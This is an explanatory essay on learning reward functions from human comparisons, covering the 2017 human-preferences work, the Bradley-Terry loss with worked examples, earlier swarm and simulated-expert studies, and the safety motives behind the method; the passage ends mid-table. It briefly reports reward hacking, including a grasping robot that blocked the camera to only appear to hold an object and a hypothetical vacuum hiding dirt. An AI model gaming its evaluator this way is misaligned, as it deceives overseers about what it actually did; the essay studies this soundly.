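# Learning rewards from human comparisons for behaviors with no programmatic objective

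## Comparisons, learned rewards and what "no programmatic objective" means

Reward learning from human comparisons is a machine learning method for teaching a behavior to an agent (a robot or program that chooses its own actions). A person watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. A computer fits a scoring rule to many such picks, and the agent then trains to score well under that rule. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. Researchers call it preference-based reinforcement learning or, more recently and more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat comparisons as one of several kinds of feedback and point to the training of large language models as the method's most impressive success so far.

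Much of the current form of reward learning from human comparisons goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Others had fitted rewards to comparisons before, but had mostly tested their methods with a simulated expert, a program that answers from a known criterion in place of a person. The 2017 team also taught behaviors for which it had no coded score, such as a simulated robot's backflip. This may have changed what reward learning was for, how researchers tested it, or mainly the size of the problems it could handle. Which of these it changed depends partly on what it means to have "no coded score", a phrase that covers several quite different situations.

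### A task that is easy to recognize and hard to code

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot sets a table. Almost anyone watching can easily tell whether the robot puts the cutlery in the right places, keeps the plates intact, avoids pointing the knife at bystanders and finishes in a reasonable time. It is harder to write these criteria as a computation on camera images and joint positions.

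In reinforcement learning, the robot receives an observation $o_t$ at each time step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as high as possible. Many formulations discount later rewards, so a plate on the table now counts for more than a plate in a minute. A trajectory is a recording of a whole run, from the bare table to the last cup, and a segment is a short clip from one.

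A programmatic objective is a reward function or success test written as code that a computer can evaluate without a person. The obvious candidate for the table is a test that gives a reward when every item is in its place. Torne and colleagues trained policies for comparison on a sparse success signal of this kind. The robots learned where the items go but not to put them down carefully, and they often dropped the plates. Code that checked only final positions would also fail to measure how carefully the robot put the items down.

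### The training loop

The alternative is to put a judge where the code would have been. The 2017 system works as follows.

1. The agent acts and the computer records its trajectories. At the start the policy is random, so a table-setting robot would merely wave its arm about.
2. A program cuts out two segments and shows them to a judge. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds. The judge could pick either clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average.
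3. The computer fits a reward model to the answers collected so far. This is a neural network that gives a number to each step, and the fitting pushes it toward higher totals for the segments that judges preferred.
4. The agent trains on those numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if they came from a coded reward.
5. The improved policy produces new behavior, from which the program cuts new segments for the judge.

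The parts run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for the judge. The reward model makes this practical, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score by hand. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

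Step 5 is essential to the method. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes what happened when the feedback stopped early. The agent kept exploring and reached situations no judge had seen, and the reward model overrated some of them. In the video game Pong, one agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing points. Fresh comparisons give people a chance to correct such errors before the agent builds on them.

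Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because their comparisons were more consistent. On the simulated robotics tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores, even when a program supplied the exact scores, probably because the scale of the scores varied so much. To choose which pairs of segments to show judges, the team fitted several reward models to resampled data and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

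### From picks to numbers

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The 2017 system uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of its numbers over the steps of segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. Such a sum is the partial return of a segment. The probability that the judge prefers the first segment is then

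$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

The computer then looks for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded answers least surprising. It measures surprise by the cross-entropy loss,

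$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the judge picked the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. A tie makes both one half, and a "can't tell" drops out of the data.

Suppose the robot lowers a plate gently in one clip and drops it the last few centimeters in the other, and the current reward model gives the clips totals of 2.0 and 1.0. Since $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ is 2.72, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the gentle clip is 7.39/10.11, or 0.731. If the judge prefers it, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the judge prefers the other clip, the loss is 1.313. Either way, the fitting step pushes the chosen clip's total up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the judge didn't choose.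 That probability is 0.269 if the judge chose the gentle clip and 0.731 if the judge chose the other.

People also press the wrong key. The 2017 team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which makes the probability $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$ and the loss 0.345. This correction has little effect on this pair, but a large one when the judge mistakenly picks a segment with a much lower total. If the totals differ by 10, it reduces the loss from that mistake from about 10 to about 3, so a single error has much less influence.

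Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. For segments of equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted probability that one segment is preferred to the other. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states more generally that preferences identify rewards only through differences in return, and that a shift shared by all trajectories doesn't affect which policy is best. This ambiguity is harmless, and the 2017 system rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. A more serious problem is that each comparison judges a whole clip, while the reward model has to assign a number to each step. In one table-setting run that Torne and colleagues plotted, a reward model fitted to "which is better overall" comparisons peaked near the end, when the robot wasn't completing anything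 in particular. This is a single illustrative run, but it shows the kind of error to expect.

The formula also assumes that people compare partial returns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes this as the most common model of human preference, but people may not judge this way. For example, the robot might carry a plate toward the table in one clip and away from it in another, placing nothing in either. If it earns reward only for placing a plate, both partial returns are zero, yet most judges would favor the first clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human comparisons fit better with regret, a measure of how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. The 2017 contractors, however, were told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to consider only what they saw in it,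 which is close to asking them to judge as the formula assumes.

Even so, most later methods keep the 2017 framework and add ways to use fewer comparisons or train the policy better, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). The table-setting robots of 2026 learned from the same loss, but judges could name the aspects they were comparing, such as speed or carefulness, and the reward model scored each one separately.

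### Four ways to be without a coded reward

Once trained, a reward model is itself code that a computer can evaluate without further human help. So "no programmatic objective" can only describe the situation before anyone collected comparisons, and even then the phrase is ambiguous.

Sometimes a coded reward exists but is hidden from the learner, as in most of the 2017 experiments. The simulated robotics tasks and Atari games came with rewards, which the experimenters withheld from the agent and used to measure its performance. Experimenters can also use a hidden reward to generate a simulated expert's comparisons. Because an environment can reveal the goal in other ways, Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score on the game screens and removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell over.

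In other cases, someone could write the reward, but nobody has done so, or nobody has done it well. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task that already has a working reward of this form. Participants without special help changed their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs. The other participants also saw a running measure of how well their reward agreed with an expert's comparisons. They made about 44 changes, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. These percentages are rough because one group had five people and the other had six. Comparisons may still be useful when a reward can be written by hand, because writing it can take a lot of work.

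For other tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes such cases to users often understanding their task only implicitly, which leaves them with no specification to provide. But a task may belong in this category only because nobody has found a reward function yet, and a few hours of work can change that. The 2017 paper said it was unclear how to hand-engineer rewards for its new behaviors, yet OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes a short reward function for one of them, the backflip. That function took two hours to write and produces a backflip, though a less elegant one than the learned reward does.

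The last possibility is that no reward function fits the judgments. Suppose three members of a household rank three table settings from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of numbers to A, B and C can reproduce these majority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, ties aside, a reward model can match majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Even a single judge's preferences must meet five conditions, derived by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, for a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action to express them. A reward model that takes in the whole history of a run can express some preferences that violate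 these conditions, but it still cannot match a majority cycle.

### Three readings of the 2017 work

You can't tell from the algorithm which of these situations applies. Christiano and colleagues used the same parameters for the tasks with a hidden reward and for the behaviors without one. What was new in 2017 is therefore open to interpretation, and the announcements and the paper support three different answers.

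There are three ways to describe what was new in the paper. The first is that it gave reward learning a new purpose. The paper's list of aims begins with tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it. OpenAI presented the work as a step toward removing the need for humans to write goal functions, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior. The second is that the paper tested an existing purpose in a new way. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the ultimate purpose was to let humans specify a goal that the environment does not contain, and that they taught the novel behaviors to test this. The third is scale. Christiano and colleagues describe their main advance over earlier work as using human feedback at the scale of deep reinforcement learning, with far more complicated behaviors as the result.

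Each reading leads to different expectations about the research before and after 2017.

| Reading | Stated aims | Algorithms | Test tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Earlier papers aim to save effort on tasks that already have a reward; later ones aim at tasks that have none | No particular change | Unscored behaviors become the main test after 2017, since they are now the point | Researchers worry most about agents that satisfy the judge without doing the task |
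| New test | Much the same before and after | Much the same before and after | Simulated experts and hidden rewards before 2017; people teaching and judging unscored behaviors from then on | Problems appear that no hidden reward could reveal, such as judges who disagree about what counts as success |
| Larger scale | Much the same before and after | The same loop, with neural networks in place of hand-built features and more machinery for saving comparisons | Bigger versions of earlier tasks, scored and unscored in similar proportion | Costly comparisons, unstable training, reward models that go wrong in situations nobody judged |

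Some of these expectations are easier to check than others. Stated aims are the easiest to find but the weakest evidence, since the aims in an introduction can go beyond what the experiments achieve. Test tasks separate the readings better. If people had already taught and judged unscored behaviors before 2017, it would be hard to argue that the test was new. The scale could still be new if the earlier example was a toy problem. Scale is the hardest reading to refute, because nearly every later system is larger than its predecessors. It would be less plausible if the unscored behaviors had revealed failures that a scored task of the same size could not have shown. The readings can also be true of different things. For example, researchers may announce a new purpose, try it out on three behaviors, and then go back to measuring progress with hidden rewards.

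## What researchers said reward learning was for

The 2017 work does not seem to have given reward learning a new purpose, because the earlier papers closest to its method also begin with tasks for which nobody could write a reward. Some of the other earlier literature reads as if reward learning had a different purpose, such as saving engineers the trouble of tuning a reward they already had.

### Robots that people could judge but not score

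In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small, possibly unreliable robots. Their main motive was to learn without a simulator, which had little to do with rewards. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm, and manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ, so simulated results are a poor guide to physical ones.

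Akrour and colleagues needed a way to tell swarm robots what to do. The usual substitute for a written reward is a demonstration, but a person can hardly demonstrate how a swarm robot should behave, and usually doesn't even know what each robot should do. They compared the problem to designing the behavior of an ant so that the colony achieves a given task. They therefore asked the expert only to judge whether one behavior served the goal better than another.

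A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) opened *APRIL* with this problem. They wrote that in swarm robotics the expert can hardly design a reward function or demonstrate the target behavior, but can often still rank what the robots do. The goal concerns the swarm as a whole, so nobody knows the reward for an individual robot. This is a stronger case of "no programmatic objective" than one where the reward is hidden from the learner or where someone could write it given time.

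Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli made a similar argument about complex robots and simulated agents in general in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Specifying behavior directly takes time and expert knowledge, and demonstrating it may be too difficult. They argued that an expert may still recognize the desired behavior in such cases, or see which of two attempts comes closer to it. They thought the expert's task in the 2011 method was too demanding, because it involved judging runs long enough to represent a whole policy. Short clips are easier to assess, and the expert and the agent need no common language.

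Five years later Christiano and colleagues put nearly the same thing first on their list of aims.

### Doubts about the numbers themselves

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues argued in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that people can often write down a reward, but the numbers in it are arbitrary. In one medical study they cited, the designers had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. They also pointed out that a corner kick in soccer is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Chess commentators had for years marked moves with symbols ranging from "blunder" to "excellent move", but programs that learned from self-play ignored them because the symbols have no numerical value.

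Their remedy was to stop requiring numbers, and even to stop requiring that every two trajectories have an order. One treatment may shrink a tumor more while another has milder side effects, and a doctor may decline to rank them. To choose between policies without a score, Fürnkranz and colleagues used a version of stochastic dominance, a way of comparing probability distributions. Let $P_\pi(\sigma{\uparrow})$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\sigma$ or something at least as good. Then $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ if

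$$P_\pi(\sigma{\uparrow}) \ge P_{\pi'}(\sigma{\uparrow}) \quad \text{for every trajectory } \sigma.$$

In their worked example there are four outcomes. D is the best and A the worst, while B and C are not ranked against each other. One policy leads to A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the other with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy has a 0.7 chance of B or better, against 0.5 for the second. For C or better the chances are 0.7 and 0.2, and for D they are 0.5 and 0.1. The first policy is therefore preferred, and this comparison doesn't require knowing how much better D is than B. However, in many pairs of policies neither passes this test against the other, which leaves the agent without a single best policy.

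The 2017 team did not take up this aim, so the purposes of reward learning did not widen steadily over time. Their reward model gives a number to every step, so it ranks any two segments of equal length, including pairs for which the judge answered "can't tell". These numbers are less arbitrary than −60 because they come from people's choices.

### Four difficulties of writing a reward

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2017) gave a systematic account of the reasons for learning rewards from preferences, tracing the trouble with hand-written rewards to four problems.

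1. Reward hacking: the agent earns the reward without performing the intended task. If a robot vacuum cleaner earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, it may cover the dirt up.
2. Reward shaping: a reward often has to guide the agent toward the goal as well as define the goal, and experimenters find it hard to balance the two.
3. Infinite rewards: designers want some events, such as a patient's death, avoided at any cost. An infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, so they have to pick an arbitrary finite one.
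4. Multi-objective trade-offs: a designer who combines several measures into one reward may not know how to weight them, and has to try one set of weights after another.

Comparisons are best suited to trade-offs, because a judge can prefer a slow robot that keeps the plates intact over a fast one that breaks them without assigning numerical weights to speed and breakage. They can also help with reward shaping. OpenAI reported that agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on the game's own reward, because the person's feedback produced a better-shaped reward.

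Rewards learned this way still cannot include infinite penalties. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference is certain only if the difference in partial return is infinite. The 2017 system also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, so its predicted probability never exceeded 0.95. A clip in which the patient dies could lose every comparison and still receive only a moderate penalty, whose size would depend partly on technical settings.

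A reward learned from people can still be hacked, through gaps in what the judge can see rather than flaws in the reward code. If the judge watches the vacuum cleaner's own camera feed, covered dirt looks like a clean floor to the judge too. OpenAI's announcement describes a similar case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its manipulator between the object and the camera and only appeared to hold it.

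Reward hacking is also the only difficulty on Wirth and colleagues' list that they took from AI safety research. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior arising from poor design. The paper treats reward hacking as a case of giving a system the wrong objective. Dario Amodei and his coauthor Paul Christiano also worked on the 2017 experiments.

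The worry about reward hacking may have entered the field only then. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013), the preliminary survey that the later one extends, doesn't mention it. This is weak evidence, because the paper also omits the other three difficulties, although Fürnkranz had published the −60 example only the year before. It is a short attempt to define preferences and sort the algorithms in a field that, by its authors' account, had no common definition of its subject. The four papers from 2011 and 2012 are stronger evidence, because none of them opens with an agent that exploits a badly written reward. Their authors worried that rewards were impossible to write, or arbitrary, but apparently not that an agent might exploit a reward in ways its designer didn't intend.

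Wirth and colleagues submitted their survey in December 2016, six months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and revised it in November 2017. The revised version cites Christiano and colleagues, so the passage on reward hacking could have been written for either draft. Either way, the credit goes to *Concrete Problems* rather than to Christiano and colleagues' backflip. Wirth and colleagues list reward hacking first among the four difficulties, but their abstract omits it and mentions shaping, non-numeric rewards and less dependence on expert knowledge. They added that shaping had attracted particular attention in recent years.

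### Feedback as a safety problem

The safety motive began outside the literature on preferences. By January 2016 Christiano was blogging about what he called AI control, roughly the problem of keeping AI systems working toward what people want. One of these posts, copied on Arbital as *Efficient feedback*, uses the running example of a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Training the program on a database of human answers would give no credit to a good answer that differed from the recorded one. It would also teach the program to answer as a person would, even where it could do better another way. Christiano preferred to have people rate the program's own answers.

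That takes a lot of human time, and each new version of the program needs fresh ratings. He suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings and using it to train the program, with both processes running in parallel. This is the core of the 2017 loop. He hadn't decided whether people should give scores or comparisons. Comparisons had the advantage that a single model of them could still be used as the program improved, while scores would need constant adjustment. The 2017 paper gave a more practical reason for using comparisons, which was that people's answers were more consistent.

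Christiano stated the aim more broadly in *Reward engineering*, a companion piece from the same blog (reposted by OliviaSchaefer on January 24, 2016). He wrote that a key goal of AI control is to use AI systems to optimize objectives that people define only implicitly or through expensive feedback. He listed the predicted-judgment idea as a "simple proposal" and thought a clever trick might still make the whole problem look much easier. OpenAI and DeepMind announced their results almost a year and a half later.

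These posts treat human effort differently from the 2011 and 2012 papers. Akrour and colleagues wanted to learn a competent policy from a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, to limit how much of the expert's time they used. Christiano wanted to make feedback cheaper so that developers could use more of it. He thought that more human interaction generally made a system easier to control, and that its expense was already keeping researchers from experimenting with methods of control.

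Christiano asked for approaches that depend little on the details of the underlying algorithm and become more efficient as algorithms improve. If the concern is with future systems much more capable than present ones, a feedback method that works only on toy problems does little to address it. The "new purpose" and "larger scale" readings are therefore compatible in his case, because his purpose required scale.

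### What the 2017 team claimed

Christiano and colleagues listed four aims in their introduction. Three of them have clear precedents.

| Aim in 2017 | Precedent in 2011 or 2012 |
|---|---|
| Solve tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate | Wilson and colleagues begin from the same situation |
| Let non-expert users teach the agent | Akrour and colleagues rely on a person with limited expertise who can still rank behaviors |
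| Scale to large problems | Mentioned as an obstacle: Akrour and colleagues noted in 2012 that related methods hardly extend to large continuous spaces |
| Be economical with feedback | Wilson and colleagues seek the target policy with as few queries as possible |

Since at least 2012, researchers had said they were targeting tasks without a reward, which is evidence against the view that this purpose was new with Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim to have discovered such tasks. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's.

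"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) claims novelty for its scale. It says that Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, while its own simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom and its Atari tasks had no hand-engineered features. "Hand-coded" is a little unfair to the swarm work, since Akrour and colleagues derived their features by clustering the robot's own sensor and motor readings and presented this as a contribution in 2011, but the difference in size is real. The 2017 paper concludes that it offers the first evidence that such techniques can be scaled up economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. For an Atari game with about 5,000 comparisons, it puts the cost of human labor at $36, at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing at $25.

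They also noted that Wilson tested with synthetic feedback, whereas they used feedback from people. They doubted whether Wilson's method would work with real human feedback. But they said this while discussing Wilson's work and didn't present the change of test as the point of the paper.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) added a reason to care about the aims it inherited from earlier work. It observed that for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, a simple reward that roughly captures the task often produces an agent that optimizes the reward without satisfying anyone's preferences. The paper connected this problem with concerns about misalignment, the gap between what people value and what a system pursues, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a *Scientific American* article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems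 in AI Safety*. It said that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step toward addressing these concerns. Its last sentence expresses the hope that powerful systems can be used "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

Christiano and colleagues open their paper with a safety argument, which none of the papers from 2011 and 2012 does. Akrour's problem was that a swarm could not learn without a reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a greater danger in a slightly wrong reward, because an agent could learn from it very well. Still, their safety argument takes up only a few sentences at the beginning and end of the paper. In between, it appears mainly as a citation where they describe the bizarre behavior of agents trained on outdated feedback.

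OpenAI's announcement, by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, reverses the proportions and emphasizes safety. It opens with safe AI systems and goals that are "a bit wrong", and it ends by calling the work representative of OpenAI's safety team. A footnote gives the older, more modest motive that human feedback may often let people specify a goal more intuitively and quickly than they could by hand. A team tuning the reward of a landing simulator would want that too, even if it had no concern about misalignment.

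### How the purpose grew afterward

A year later, safety had gone from a motive to the main subject. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which they called the agent alignment problem. Such an agent has to understand those intentions and achieve them robustly. Christiano and colleagues had spoken of a step toward addressing concerns about misalignment, but Leike and colleagues proposed training agents on reward models as a research direction for solving the problem. Their proposal covers any task a user might have in mind and does not single out swarms or tumors.

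In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020, which he traced to views he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve having people evaluate a system's actions and training the system to produce actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps to prove unworkable, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. On this account, the method was a starting point, useful partly because researchers could study where it failed.

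Christiano was answering critics who said the research had done more harm than good. They argued that it had helped make ChatGPT a success, which drew money into AI and set off a race between companies. Christiano wasn't persuaded that the overall effect was negative, but he also rejected the assumption that any progress with the method is progress on alignment. People can improve a technique for different reasons than its inventors had. A company that wants a more pleasant chatbot can use the same reward model as a researcher who worries about misaligned goals.

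### Whether introductions can be trusted

All this evidence is open to the objection that researchers can easily mention swarm robots or human values in the first paragraph of an introduction, then run a standard benchmark and never return to the subject.

If purpose means what researchers tried to achieve in their experiments, the early papers had more modest purposes than their introductions suggest. Akrour and colleagues gave swarms as the motivation for APRIL but tested it on a car that has to climb a hill and on a cancer treatment problem. Wilson and colleagues wrote about experts who can recognize good behavior but can't demonstrate it, then used a program as the expert on four benchmarks. Fürnkranz and colleagues objected to arbitrary numerical rewards, but the first implementation of their framework derived its preferences from numerical utilities.

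A stated aim is more likely to be serious, and not just an attractive way to open a paper, if it made the work harder. Some of the early aims did. Akrour and colleagues wanted to do without a simulator, so they couldn't use informative features such as a robot's distance from its target and had to build a substitute from the robot's logs. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave up using a single score and had to find another way to compare policies.

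The design of the 2017 algorithm suits the safety motive and the aim of saving engineers' time equally well, so it can't show which of them was at work. Nothing in the algorithm would have to change if Christiano and colleagues had cared only about saving time. They used reinforcement learning settings already known to work well and adjusted only the one that encourages exploration. A safety researcher might also want this, since a method that fits existing systems is easier to adopt.

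Christiano's blog posts are better evidence because he described the learned evaluator, and his reasons for wanting it, well before there were any results to advertise. He therefore cannot have invented the safety rationale afterward to make the backflip seem important. The posts also make his 2023 recollections more credible than they would be alone. But they establish the motive of only one of the six authors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that Amodei shared at least the general concern about wrong objectives. Neither source establishes the wider field's motives. As late as November 2017, a survey of the field by Wirth and colleagues included safety as just one borrowed item in a list of four.

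## Experiments before 2017 with a simulated expert

In the experiments of the four papers from 2011 and 2012, a program rather than a person compared the agent's runs. The learner received the result of each comparison but had no access to the rule that produced it. The programs had quite different designs, and some contained no reward function.

### APRIL's car and its cancer patient

In APRIL, the expert compares each new run with the best run so far, so every answer provides one bit. The learner represents a run $u$ by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster of its sensor and motor readings. Akrour and colleagues assumed that the expert's opinion of a run is a weighted sum of these shares, $\langle w, u\rangle$, and refitted the weights $w$ after every answer.

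Many sets of weights usually fit the answers collected so far. Under some of them a candidate run $u_x$ beats the current best run $u_t$, and under others it loses. APRIL's selection rule approximates the expected utility of selection,

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u_x) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(\langle w,u_x\rangle, \langle w,u_t\rangle)\right],$$

which averages the score of the better run over all the weights that remain possible. A candidate that could turn out much better than the current best is therefore worth showing even if it will probably lose, because the current best is still there to fall back on. The exact average takes too long to compute. Akrour and colleagues replaced it with two sets of weights, one fitted as if the candidate had won and the other as if it had lost.

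They first tested this selection rule on an artificial problem. A program simulated the expert by drawing random weights in 10 to 100 dimensions, hidden from the learner, and ranking points by them. The expert's ranking rule therefore had exactly the form that the learner assumed, which was not the case in the two more realistic problems that followed.

In mountain car, a standard test problem, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the summit. The simulated expert preferred the run that reached the summit sooner. If neither run reached it, the expert preferred the one that came closer at any point in its 1,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues scored the learned policies by how many steps they took to reach the summit.

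In the cancer problem, the agent chooses a drug dose $a_t$ between 0 and 1 each month for a year. Tumor size $m_t$ starts at 1.3 and toxicity $x_t$, the harm done by the drug, starts at 0. With $d_t = a_t - 0.5$ for the distance of the dose from one half, the monthly changes are

$$m_{t+1} - m_t = 0.15\max(x_0,x_t) - 1.2\,d_t\,\mathbf{1}(m_t>0) + \varepsilon,$$
$$x_{t+1} - x_t = 1.2\,d_t + 0.1\max(m_0,m_t) + \varepsilon,$$

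where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\mathbf{1}(m_t>0)$ is 1 while there is a tumor and 0 otherwise. The simulated expert favored the run with the smallest sum of tumor size and toxicity after twelve months, and the same sum served as the score.

This rule treats a unit of tumor as exactly as bad as a unit of toxicity, which is a medical judgment. Without noise, a dose of 0.5 in the first month leaves a tumor of 1.30 and a toxicity of 0.13, while a dose of 0.8 leaves 0.94 and 0.49. Both sums are 1.43, so if treatment stopped there, the program would rate the two outcomes as equal, though many doctors might not. The simulated patients can also die, but the rule as Akrour and colleagues describe it has no term for death.

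They wrote that "none of these problems has a reward function", yet they emulated the expert's preferences "for the sake of reproducibility". The learner received no reward function, but the rule that ranked runs by their final sum is a programmatic objective. Giving the agent the negative of that sum at the last step turns the rule into a reward function. Other researchers had already written rewards for both problems. Mountain car usually has a penalty for every step, and the cancer problem comes from the medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death.

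Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a demonstration, in this case an expert's run. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second iteration on the cancer problem and after an average of seven iterations in mountain car. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons on both problems, a good result given that it started without a demonstration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer, did not catch up within the number of iterations tested.

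These figures are averages over 101 runs. With human judges, 15 comparisons per run would require 1,515 judgments for one condition. The cancer problem had four noise levels and mountain car added a fifth condition, so the total would be 7,575 judgments. If each comparison took a minute to watch and judge, that would be about 126 hours, not counting the comparisons for CMA-ES. Each query also depends on the previous answers, so judgments from one run can't be reused in another, and any change to the algorithm means collecting new ones.

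No people took part in the study. Using them for every run would have taken too long, but a single run needs only 15 judgments, or 15 minutes at the same pace. Five volunteers could have shown whether people's answers lead to a similar result.

### An expert that compares clips with a target policy

Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal policy by hand for each of four tasks. Their simulated expert compared the learner's clips with what this policy would have done from the same starting point, rather than adding up a hidden reward for each clip and picking the larger total.

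Let $d(\xi)$ be the expected distance between a clip $\xi$ and a clip produced by the target policy, where the distance adds up the differences in state and action at every step. The program preferred clip $\xi_1$ to clip $\xi_2$ with probability

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2)-d(\xi_1)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$, which sets the amount of noise, was 1. If the first clip is at distance 2 from the target and the second at distance 3, the program picks the first 84% of the time. If the distances differ by only 0.1, it picks the closer clip 54% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss.

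Wilson and colleagues used reward only for evaluation. After a given number of queries, they ran the policy most likely to be the target according to the learner and reported its return. The simulated expert therefore answered queries by a different rule from the one used to score the result, although the two rules were related because the target policies were nearly optimal under the reward.

In mountain car, every step before the summit carries the same penalty, so two ten-step clips that both end short of the summit have equal partial returns. An expert that compared rewards would rank them equally. Wilson's program could still rank one higher because it looked more like the target policy's climb, and people would probably have a preference too.

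In other ways the simulated expert is less like a person. It rates clips by their resemblance to one particular solution, so a clip that makes equally good progress by a different route gets a lower rating. It also needs a policy that already solves the task, so it could have demonstrated every task, unlike the people Wilson and colleagues had in mind.

Besides mountain car, the tasks were swinging up a two-link robot called the acrobot, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing a bicycle. The experiments compared random queries with two ways of choosing them. One showed clips from two plausible policies that behaved differently, and the other chose the query expected to change the learner's beliefs most. In mountain car, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match its results with 50 chosen by expected change in belief. Random queries often paired clips that were hard to tell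 apart. On the acrobot, however, 25 random queries were enough to find the target policy, and on the bicycle the way queries were chosen made little difference.

People would have had to make at least 10,000 judgments to answer the random queries in mountain car alone, at 500 queries per run, because Wilson and colleagues averaged their results over at least 20 runs (their text gives 20 and a caption 50).

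### Other rules for the same job

Three other papers used simulated experts of several kinds. One of them, *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), introduced a method that works without a model of how the environment responds to actions. Its simulated expert is the standard kind, which compares totals of a hidden reward.

| Experiment | How the program chose | What the learner received | How the researchers scored success |
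|---|---|---|---|
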